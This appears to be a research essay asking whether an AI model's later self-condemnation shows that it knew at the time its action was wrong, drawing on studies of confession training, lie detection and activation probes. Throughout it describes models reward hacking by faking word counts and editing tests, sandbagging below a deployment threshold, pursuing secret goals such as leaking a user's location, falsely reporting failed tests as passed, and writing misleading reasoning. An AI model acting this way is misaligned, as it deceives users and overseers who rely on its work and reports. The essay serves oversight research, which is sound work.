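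When a model condemns its own action despite a bias toward leniency, that is mainly evidence that the action was wrong, rather than that the model recognized this while acting. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate their actions, not to say what they had recognized while taking them. Claude Opus 4 rated a leak at 0 as its own act and at 10 in a new conversation. It may have registered the danger only in the new conversation, or it may have represented the danger all along and been lenient only in its rating.

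## Where does training break the comparison with people?

In one OpenAI experiment, a model learned to cheat and to report its cheating during the same training run. It had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and a weaker model that counted badly scored the results. The model learned to fool the weaker model by printing a count after each sentence, such as "(12)", even when the count was wrong. After each answer, it wrote a separate report on whether it had followed the instructions, which the weaker model also scored. As training went on, the weaker model caught fewer of the bad answers, but the model reported more of its failures, eventually nearly all of them.

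OpenAI describes the experiment in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) and calls the reports confessions. The main answer earns reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, while the confession earns reward only for honesty, and its reward never affects the main answer's.

The main difference between models and people is that developers train both what a model does and what it says about what it does, often with different data and rewards. If a colleague says that padding expenses is dishonest, we assume she also thought so when she padded hers a few days earlier, because we expect people to keep the same standards from one situation to the next. A model that learned its standard in conversations and its exploits in scored tasks may apply the standard only when somebody asks.

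### Where self-descriptions come from

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can rarely find out where a model picked up a statement about itself. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, investigated where small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo 2, had learned to talk about whether they are conscious. The developers of both families have published the training text and intermediate versions of the models.

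The stock denial was almost absent from the text used in pretraining but common in the much smaller set of example conversations used afterward. Those examples made the models speak as AIs by default, and later training on preferred and rejected answers suppressed their claims to be conscious. Šekrst notes that nobody checks a model's internal states during this process.

Šekrst argues that a statement is evidence about the speaker's inner state only if it is about the speaker and depends on that state. We learn about the weather from a witness because the weather influences what she says. By this standard, a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim to have it. Likewise, if a model had learned to say "I knew it was wrong" or "I didn't realize" regardless of what it had represented, neither statement would be evidence of whether it knew.

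These results come from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and from a question that can't be answered by reading a transcript. A model asked about its plan to cheat can at least examine the plan. But another of Šekrst's findings applies more directly. Most of the trained self-description disappeared when Šekrst removed the formatting that marks each speaker's turn. So a model can have a settled way of talking about itself that appears in one format but not in another.

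### Children and stickers

People also learn norms from others, and they can learn to state a norm long before they follow it. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave children four scented stickers each. They let some children share their stickers with a child they would not meet, and asked others how many they *should* share. Children aged 3 and 4 said 1.76 on average, but those of the same age who had a real choice gave away 0.50. At ages 5 and 6, the figures were 2.00 and 1.15. By ages 7 and 8, children gave away 1.71, close to the equal split that children that age endorsed.

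The question also affected the reasons the children gave. Of the youngest children whose reasons the researchers could classify, 90% cited fairness or kindness when explaining what they should share. Only 20% did so when explaining what they had shared, and the rest talked about what they wanted, such as keeping a favorite color.

A model that condemns cheating when asked but cheats when a score is at stake looks like these children. But when Smith and colleagues asked a further group how many stickers they *would* share, the younger children correctly predicted they would keep more than half of them. They seem to have known both the norm and that they would not follow it, although different children answered each question. Models, by contrast, tend to predict that they will behave better than they do.

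Excuses and apologies are social too. A child may learn to say "I shouldn't have hit him" because it ends the scolding, without having thought about it while hitting. So people and models learn norms in ways that differ mostly in degree.

People and models differ more in how far conduct can diverge from the norm. A child who admits to breaking a window may earn praise for honesty but still lose her allowance, so her lessons about confessing and about breaking windows affect each other. OpenAI designed its training to prevent this mutual influence. A developer can also give a model contradictory lessons about the two thousands of times without the model facing any consequences for the contradiction, whereas a person who contradicts herself that way usually has friends or a boss who notice.

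### Separate rewards, shared weights

Training a model's self-descriptions changes the same weights as training its conduct, so it may change the conduct too. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each model's reactions all expressed one belief about the self, such as being incapable. Models trained on reactions expressing incapability were later about three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to say "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly.

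Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behavior. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed the behavior they were predicting.

These results count against the idea that a model's self-description has no effect on anything else. A model that has learned to call cheating wrong may cheat less, or may represent cheating as wrong while doing it. But Wu and colleagues trained each model on a single consistent belief, and the effect weakened when they replaced some of the reactions with ones based on a different belief. A developer who rewards disapproval of cheating in conversation but accidentally rewards cheating in programming tasks is also training the model inconsistently.

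The strength of the link therefore probably varies between models and has to be measured. It seems to have been weak in o3, since telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference.

### Admissions that cost nothing

The hearsay exception for self-damaging statements, in *Rule 804* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, applies only if the statement was against the speaker's interest when he made it. The Third Circuit quoted a warning from the rule's advisory committee that a suspect in custody who admits guilt and implicates someone else may only want "to curry favor with the authorities". His confession may then be in his interest, even though it sounds damaging.

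Confession training deliberately rewards a model for admitting misbehavior. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare it to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so, and keep the reward it got by cheating.

They use an example to explain why an honest confession should earn more reward than a lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more on average. Suppose also that if the model denied cheating, it would fool the judge of its confession half the time. Admitting the cheating then earns more as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because the model can point to the code that fooled the tests.

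An admission from such a model no longer has the force of an admission against interest. If training has removed the model's leniency toward its own work, the admission also loses any extra credibility it would have had from going against that leniency.

A confession may still be reliable because OpenAI rewards accurate confessions, not just admissions. We trust a thermometer because somebody has checked it, even though it has no stake in being right. Confessions could become trustworthy in the same way, but only on matters a judge can check, such as the number of words in an answer or the code that fooled a test. OpenAI also asks the model to list any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls it encountered while producing the answer, which is a question about its earlier states. Unless the reasoning trace mentions an uncertainty, the judge has no good way to tell whether the model encountered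 it then or thought of it while writing the list. The reward may therefore teach the model to report its conduct accurately but not what it recognized at the time.

### What confession training changed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehavior, such as hacking tests and violating instructions. On average across these evaluations, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time.

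The 4.4% is the share of all the model's answers, including those where it behaved well, in which it misbehaved and didn't confess. If it misbehaved in half of its answers, it failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehavior. If it misbehaved in a tenth of them, it failed to confess to 44%. The lower figure is probably closer, since OpenAI chose the tests to provoke misbehavior, but we can't calculate how often the model fails to confess its misbehavior from the 4.4% alone.

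Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, the training made little difference, because the model seldom claimed to have misbehaved even before this training. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to name an instruction it had broken and give the misbehavior as the reason. Before training, it more often said it was unsure whether it had misbehaved.

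A model's confessions can improve without the model becoming more honest. The reward also depends on how complete the confession is, so the model may have learned to check its answers more carefully. Similarly, a person who starts reading more carefully will find more faults in their own work and other people's, even if they never lied before.

On one test the confessions appeared to get worse. The model could read that nobody would deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose to stay below that score. After training, in many of its confessions, the model admitted to the wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it gave them to avoid the threshold. Barak and colleagues consider most of these confessions borderline. But the missing reason matters most to anyone who wants to know what the model recognized while acting, because a model that had simply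 made mistakes could also admit to wrong answers.

### Confused or deliberate?

OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from cases where the model was genuinely confused, and Barak and colleagues report that the model was more likely to confess honestly when it had misbehaved intentionally. This is evidence against the view that a trained confession is just a habit. We would expect this pattern if confessions drew on what the model represented while acting, but not if the model confessed merely because confessing was rewarded.

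The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers told confusion from intent, and Barak and colleagues refer readers to the research paper for that analysis. OpenAI's summary mentions two kinds of confusion. In the first, the instructions were ambiguous. That ambiguity is visible in the text, and it would also make it harder for an outside reader to say that the model had broken the instructions. In the second, the model "simply didn't realize it had made a mistake." This kind concerns the model's state, but the researchers need evidence of it that is independent of the confession. If they inferred it partly from the model's failure to confess, the argument would be circular. If they relied on the model's reasoning trace, the confessing model might have been able to read the same trace.

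Deliberate cheating also tends to leave more obvious signs than an honest mistake does. Code that switches off a timer has no innocent purpose, whereas an honest miscount leaves only a sentence that is one word too short. Barak and colleagues expect confessions to be easier for more egregious misbehavior. A model that reread its answer like a stranger would therefore also confess to a larger share of its deliberate cheating than of its honest mistakes.

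OpenAI's example fits both explanations. A user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it should approximate the counts and that they "may not be exact". It then labeled the first sentence "(12)". In its confession, the model wrote that it had tried but failed, and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. The reasoning is good evidence that the model recognized beforehand that the counts might be wrong, but the confession seems more like the result of counting again.

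The model can write accurate confessions even when it has produced no reasoning trace, so it is not just repeating one. It might be drawing on earlier activations, as Barak and colleagues hope, or detecting the fault from the answer alone.

A second model could help settle this by writing confessions from the same transcripts. If it missed the same cases, the first model's earlier states would probably add little to its confessions. If the first model did better, especially on breaches that are hard to see in the text, that would be much stronger evidence of a link to those states. Barak and colleagues leave for future work the related question of whether a model confesses more accurately to its own answers than to another model's. For now, the difference between confused and deliberate cases is good evidence that confessions track something about the particular case, but only modest evidence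 that this is what the model recognized.

### From trivia to secret goals

Other researchers have used very little training to change what a model admits. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and, when asked, said it was false, while in the other half it gave a right answer and confirmed it.

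Li and colleagues then gave the model long tasks with instructions that included a goal it had to keep confidential. For instance, while organizing a day trip, it had to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. Afterward, the researchers asked it to choose between "I have hidden goals beyond helping the user" and a denial.

Without the training, the model always denied having a hidden goal. With it, the model almost always admitted to a hidden goal when it had one, and claimed one at most 1% of the time when it had none. The F1 score, which is high only if the model admits to most hidden goals and most of its admissions are true, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the goals' details, depending on the task, up from none.

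Both versions of the model had the secret goal in their context, and training changed whether the model disclosed it. The untrained model's denial therefore wasn't evidence of ignorance, nor was the trained model's admission evidence of remorse. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to discover what a model is trying to do. It is weaker evidence about memory, because the model could read its goal in the instructions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals what a model was told to do, whether or not the model did it. The models achieved the secret goals in between 45% and 100% of attempts.

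The trained model was less willing to say that its behavior could cause harm, partly because some of the goals, such as booking only overpriced flights on one airline, were not clearly harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that post-training makes models more reluctant to call themselves "harmful" than "non-compliant". If so, how harshly a model condemns itself may partly reflect which words it has learned to avoid.

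### Confessing to traits a model does not have

Models can also confess to things that are not true of them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at AISI asked three models about four traits that other researchers had trained into experimental models. The traits included fabricating citations in answers about AI safety and dodging requests that could increase animal suffering. Nobody had trained these three models to have any of the traits. Yet Meta's Llama 3.3 70B confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the 40 questions about each trait, while two Qwen models confessed on 0% to 2.5%.

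Some of Llama's confessions may have been partly true, since a model can fabricate citations without being trained to. But its other answers suggest that it was responding to the wording of the questions. It answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked whether it had a "secret objective".

Cooney and colleagues put the same questions to a model that did have a hidden objective, which was to exploit biases in the reward models that score AI answers. The model answered that it had a hidden objective, but then denied that anyone had trained it to exploit these biases, and said yes when asked whether it secretly aimed to take over the world. An auditor who saw only the first answer would have thought the model was being candid.

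People who confess falsely have usually been accused or pressured in some other way, but Llama 3.3 did so when asked only a yes-or-no question. Llama is also old and fairly weak by current standards, and the Qwen models did much better. In a separate set of 11 questions about deliberately underperforming on tests, Llama made three false confessions, while three models from Google and OpenAI made none. False confessions are therefore not inevitable, but a model's confessions are weak evidence until someone has measured how often it confesses falsely. These questions were about general traits, and a model may be less easily misled when it can examine a transcript of what it did.

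### False statements without a contrary belief

Cooney and colleagues question whether models that researchers have trained to lie are really lying. They define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes is false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe it is blue. But it might have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might have learned the response as a reflex, without representing it as false.

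They examined seven families of such models and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. One family's creators trained it to do badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password, but wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose).

Researchers can look for a hidden belief by giving the model a task that depends on it. Some researchers had trained models to treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. If such a model really believes the user is a woman, it should use feminine forms when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. On such tasks, an earlier model trained to think the user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues trained new models that reasoned explicitly about their secret, and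 the better of the two base models they used behaved as if it held the intended belief in 78% of cases. So training can sometimes instill a real belief along with the denial.

The same uncertainty applies to a model's reports about cheating. If training taught the model to exploit a scoring program purely as a reflex, its statement "I knew it was cheating" would be false.

Researchers cannot yet settle such cases by examining a model's internal activity. Cooney and colleagues trained a detector on a model's activations as it answered the question "did you lie?" They scored the detector by averaging the shares of lies and honest answers it correctly classified, so guessing would score 0.5. Its median score was 0.81 when a prompt had told the model to lie and 0.65 when the model had been trained to lie. Trained lies may leave weaker traces than prompted ones, or some statements the researchers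 labeled as lies may not have been lies.

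## How much should a self-condemnation count as evidence that the model knew?

A self-condemnation is evidence of prior recognition only if the model would have been less likely to produce it without prior recognition. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(condemnation, given prior recognition) ÷ P(condemnation, given no prior recognition)

The odds that the model knew at the time, given its answer, are the odds before it answered multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the answer is no evidence of what the model knew, however sincere it sounds.

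How strongly a self-condemnation suggests that the model knew depends on how often the model also condemns acts it had not recognized as cheating. Suppose a model cheated in 200 runs and recognized the cheating as it acted in 100 of them. It later condemns 95 of the recognized acts and 90 of the unrecognized ones. A condemnation then raises the probability that the model knew at the time from 50% to only 51% (95 out of 185). If the model had condemned only 30 of the unrecognized acts, the probability would rise to 76% (95 out of 125).

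The starting probability matters too. If prior recognition was 20% likely to begin with, the more favorable figures would raise that to only 44%.

The denominator of the fraction is the baseline rate, which is how often a model condemns a wrong act that it did not recognize as wrong while acting. Nobody knows this rate for o3, so nobody can say how much its answers to METR should count as evidence.

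### Ten answers about one plan

o3 gave METR the same answer 10 times, and it is tempting to count this as 10 pieces of evidence. With the invented rates of 95% and 30%, multiplying even odds by the ratio 10 times would give odds of about 100,000 to 1.

That calculation would be right only if the answers were independent. But *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* explains that the same text always puts a model in the same state. Ten answers to the same question about the same transcript can therefore differ only because the software chooses tokens at random. A state that makes "no" 98% likely will usually produce 10 "no"s in a row, whether the 98% comes from something the model represented while acting or from a fresh comparison of the plan with the request.

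Repetition therefore measures how reliably the model gives that answer to that transcript, and 10 repetitions give only a rough estimate. A model that answered "no" 75% of the time would still answer "no" all 10 times in about 6% of such tests.

Asking about 10 different acts would be more informative, but the answers still would not be independent evidence. A model that had learned to condemn anything resembling a shortcut would condemn all 10, whatever it had recognized when it acted.

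### Would another model give the same verdict?

To measure the baseline rate directly, researchers would need a collection of wrong acts that the model was known not to have recognized as wrong. They can instead estimate the rate by having a different model, which did not perform the acts, judge the same transcripts. If the second model condemns 90% of the acts, the text alone is enough to produce most condemnations, and the baseline rate is probably high. If it condemns only 30%, the original model may be drawing on something the text does not show, or it may just be a better or harsher judge.

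Even if the two models agreed, that would not prove the original didn't know at the time that it was doing something wrong. A driver who knew he was speeding and a stranger who sees the speed camera photo will both say he was speeding.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues at OpenAI left open whether confessions are more accurate when a model reports on its own transcripts than on another model's.

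*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) comes closest among later work to answering this question. It tested ways of detecting misconduct by Qwen3.6-27B, including changing an answer to please the user, claiming to have run code it hadn't, and proposing to cheat on a programming task. Having produced the transcript gave Qwen no visible advantage in detecting the misconduct. When the researchers simply asked Qwen about its conduct, its answers had an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.793 when it read the same conversation as text in a user's message and 0.828 for GLM-5.3, a larger outside model.

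The researchers then added a separate "observer" role to Qwen and trained it to answer questions about Qwen's behavior. The observer shares Qwen's weights and can draw on its activations. It scored 0.907, while two other models trained on the same questions and answers scored 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that access to a model's internals helps. But both other models scored well below GLM-5.3, which had no such training, so they may have been poor judges. Training GLM-5.3 on the same material would be a fairer comparison.

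This also differs somewhat from the comparison OpenAI had in mind, which requires one confessing model to report on both its own transcripts and other models'. And the questions were about what Qwen did, so even a perfect score would not show what Qwen recognized at the time.

The outsider can be as simple as a classifier. In the experiments Singh and colleagues examined, a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models' apparent introspection. An outsider can also do well because models tend to misbehave in the same situations. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 10% of the reliably measurable variation in reward hacking was specific to a particular model, so self-knowledge could add little in that case.

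### Taking away the earlier states

A fresh copy of the model is a better comparison than a different model, because it is equally good at reading transcripts. But if the copy receives exactly the same conversation, it recomputes the same internal states as the original, so researchers have to present the act differently, for instance by pasting the transcript into a user's message. If the copy then condemned the act much less often, the earlier states would seem to have contributed to the original condemnation.

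Self-attribution bias complicates this test. Khullar and colleagues found that models tend to judge an action more harshly when it appears in a user's message than in their own turn. This bias alone might make a fresh copy condemn an act more often, which could hide a real contribution from the earlier states.

Researchers can avoid the problem by varying the states while keeping the words the same, as in the prefill experiment. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a question, such as what the capital of France is. The document either gave the answer or was about something irrelevant, such as snow melting on hills. After answering "Paris", the model had to report whether the answer came from the document or its own knowledge.

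Before asking for the report, the researchers replaced the model's cached states for the question and answer with those from a run with the other kind of document. They counted only runs in which the model had given the expected answer and report before any swap. In all of these runs, the report changed to match the swapped states, even though the words and the document stayed the same. Changing the document after the model had answered never changed the report.

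The reports therefore depended on the model's states from when it answered, but the reports could still be inaccurate. A model that gave the capital of France from memory might name the document as its source just because the document also contained "Paris". Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the states record which source the model used or only which sources were available.

A similar test for cheating could use two runs with identical code, where the user had forbidden the shortcut in one and allowed it in the other. If swapping the model's internal states on the code between the runs changed whether it later condemned the code, its judgment would depend on more than rereading the user's instructions.

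### Innocent twins

A model's self-condemnation is little evidence that it knew if it condemns nearly everything. Researchers can check for this by also asking it to judge an act that looks much the same but was allowed. If the model cheated by switching off a timer, the comparison might be a case where the user asked for the timer to be switched off. A model that condemns both is probably reacting to how the code looks or to being asked for a judgment.

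A judge that catches every liar may still accuse many honest sources. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) asked models to use a verified record to work out whether the source reporting their rewards was honest or lying. In one situation, Qwen 72B caught every liar but cleared only 61.7% of the honest sources. If it called the remaining honest sources liars, it was only 2.6 times as likely to accuse a liar as an honest source. Qwen 32B missed 6.6% of the liars but cleared 84.4% of the honest sources, which gives a ratio of about 6 on the same assumption. These models were judging the honesty of another source, but the same arithmetic applies when models judge themselves.

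OpenAI also counts false alarms in its confession tests, which are cases where a model followed its instructions but confessed anyway. This count is useful, but it differs from the baseline rate, which is how often a model condemns acts that were wrong but that it did not recognize as wrong at the time. A perfect reader with no access to the model's earlier states would raise no false alarms, yet its baseline rate would be 100% because it would always condemn the cheating. Many false alarms make a model's condemnations less credible, but having few shows only that the model can classify acts correctly.

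### Acts the model did not perform

Researchers can better estimate the baseline rate of self-condemnation by inserting someone else's act into the model's turn, much as Johansson and Hall handed people a photograph they had not chosen. Since the model did not choose the act, it cannot have recognized the act as wrong while choosing it.

Chaurasia, Tan and Li inserted wrong answers to exam questions into GPT-4.1's turn and then asked whether its reply had been truthful. With no other instructions, the model readily confessed to the wrong answers, but when a prompt told it to defend its answer, it no longer confessed reliably.

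They also trained two versions of GPT-4.1 to admit errors and asked each whether wrong answers were correct. Both versions rejected 89% of the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gives by itself. Of the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 does give, one version rejected only 27% and the other 47%. The models may have accepted these answers because they believed them, rather than out of the leniency toward their own work that the gap suggests. Someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia won't catch that mistake in her own exam. A fair comparison would use acts that the model can recognize as wrong no matter who performed them.

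If a model condemns other people's acts as readily as its own, its condemnations probably don't depend on whether it performed the acts. If it denies performing other people's acts but acknowledges its own, that suggests it has access to its earlier states, unless it is relying on a clue such as formatting.

### Asking before the act

Suppose a model, when asked, says that the user would object to switching off the timer, and then switches it off. This is better evidence that the model knew than a later confession would be, because the predicted objection was in its context when it acted. But the question may change what the model does, as the mirror seems to have changed what Batson's participants did. To avoid this, researchers can copy the conversation just before the act, ask the question in one copy and let the other continue without it. The answer shows what the model could conclude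 at that point if asked, but not that it reached the same conclusion in the copy where nobody asked.

Models often act differently from how they judge. In *DelegationBench* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite judged proposed actions in 48 scenarios and chose to ask the user first 47.5% of the time, but it asked in only 4.2% of episodes when it had to act in those scenarios with tools. Every model tested asked less often when acting. Ozer and Nti found only a weak correlation (.30) between models' stated willingness to take shortcuts and how often they cheated, which could easily be due to chance. Their two studies used different tasks and few models, so a stronger relation may exist.

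*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) examined the internal states of models that judged an action should be blocked but still preferred to take it. When the models chose, those states contained information that predicted whether the action was safe. But when the researchers altered the states that controlled the judgment, the choice changed much less than the judgment did. A model might therefore represent an action as forbidden while taking it, without the representation having much influence on the choice. The researchers may also have been able to read information from the states that the model wasn't using at all.

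### Neutral and accusing questions

An accusing question can raise the baseline rate at which a model condemns acts it didn't recognize as wrong at the time. If a model condemned 30% of such acts when asked "Did this follow the instructions?" and 90% when asked "Why did you cheat?", its answer to the second question would be very weak evidence that it knew.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that models confessed to planted quirks at very different rates depending on which of three versions of the question they were asked. One control model, which had learned from a harmless teacher model and had no planted quirk, still confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals, such as maximizing engagement and collecting data. The question largely determined these details. A model's confession, like a police suspect's, can therefore be specific without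 being true.

Some changes in wording make little difference. Khullar and colleagues found only minor differences when they told models to judge fairly or objectively. Cooney and colleagues worded their lie detector's question three ways, asking whether the model had lied, been honest or been truthful. The detector's median accuracy was 0.82 when they asked about lying and 0.79 for each of the other wordings. Because the effect of wording depends so much on the setting, researchers need to measure it for the question they plan to ask.

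### What models write while they act

Evidence from the time of the act can be strong even if it is rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model writes "this is cheating" in its reasoning in 20% of the runs where it recognizes the cheating and in 1% of those where it does not. Finding the phrase would raise a 50% probability that the model recognized the cheating to 95%, while not finding it would lower that probability only to 45%.

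In *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), after 23 failures on a programming problem, GPT-OSS-20B wrote "I might cheat" in its reasoning and named a forbidden function that would give it the answer. That phrase is hard to explain if the model had not already recognized this as cheating. In another example, Qwen3.6-27B had instructions not to modify the tests, but reasoned that one test contained a typo. Qwen often gave reasons like this when it edited tests in these experiments. It may have believed them, or it may have been making an excuse in advance, as May thinks people often do.

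In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and had a language model classify what agents wrote in 681 runs where they cheated. In 59.3% of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. This doesn't mean awareness of cheating was widespread, because in 42.7% of the runs the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In only about 17% did the agent explicitly question the method's validity, which is much closer to recognizing that the user might object.

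A model's written reasoning can also be misleading. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet and its actions were consistent with knowing this. Someone who relied on this reasoning alone would have concluded that the model did not realize it could do real harm.

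### The "task badness" signal

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues looked for a state inside models that comes before cheating. They had three models write stories about 50 ordinary tasks, such as tuning an old piano or fixing a leak, some going well and some going badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They call the difference between a model's average activations on the two kinds of story the task badness direction. To check it, they told the models that a fix had failed the tests for the Nth time. Activation along this direction rose with the number of failures up to about 10, but not with the number of seconds the tests had taken.

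They then gave Qwen programming tasks with contradictory tests that it could pass only by cheating. Over the 10 turns before Qwen first edited a test, the signal rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. It hardly rose in runs without cheating. The rise separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.77.

The level of the signal was much less informative than its rise. In 73% of honest runs, the signal at some point reached the level at which cheating runs typically cheated. Even if it reached that level in every cheating run, a cheating run would be only about 1.4 times as likely to reach it as an honest run.

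The signal also seems to influence cheating. On one task, subtracting it from Qwen's activations reduced cheating from 97% to 39%. Subtracting twice as much stopped the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. The signal's natural rise was only about a tenth the size of the smaller subtraction, so the signal probably accounts for only part of ordinary cheating.

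### Why "going badly" is not "doing wrong"

The researchers built the signal from stories about people like a piano tuner whose strings keep snapping, who knows the job is going badly but has done nothing wrong. There is therefore no reason to expect the signal to represent a conflict with the user's wishes. In GPT-OSS, it was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. In Qwen, it fell almost to its level on solvable tasks by the end of the cheating runs. That drop makes sense if the signal tracks failure, since passing the tests ends the failure, but recognition that cheating was wrong should not disappear because the cheating succeeded.

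Qwen's activations also moved toward guilt, shame and remorse before it cheated, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74. This looks more like recognition of wrongdoing, but many negative emotions rose together, and shame was among the emotions most similar to task badness. A model could represent something like shame about failing the tests before it considered cheating.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness drives cheating only when the model knows it is cheating. Their evidence is a business task in which Gemma could copy a competitor's work and showed no clear sign of seeing this as wrong. Changing the task badness signal had no effect on cheating there. But in most runs where Gemma cheated, it did so after at most one rejection, so it may have had little failure to react to. One task is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

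A signal that the model recognized an act as forbidden would have to differ between that act and the same act done with permission, when the task is going equally badly in both cases. Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview may have come closer to finding one. Anthropic's tools detected internal features related to concealment and avoiding suspicion during unauthorized acts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A model that represents a need to hide something probably also represents that someone would object to it.

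Even a reliable sign that a model recognized its cheating at the time wouldn't show that its later confession depended on that recognition. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, offer a way to investigate this. They trained models to make choices for fictitious characters and found that the models that described their preferences accurately used more similar internal components for choosing and reporting than the models that didn't. If a model also used similar components to cheat and to condemn the cheating, we would have more reason to think the condemnation drew on what the model represented when it acted.
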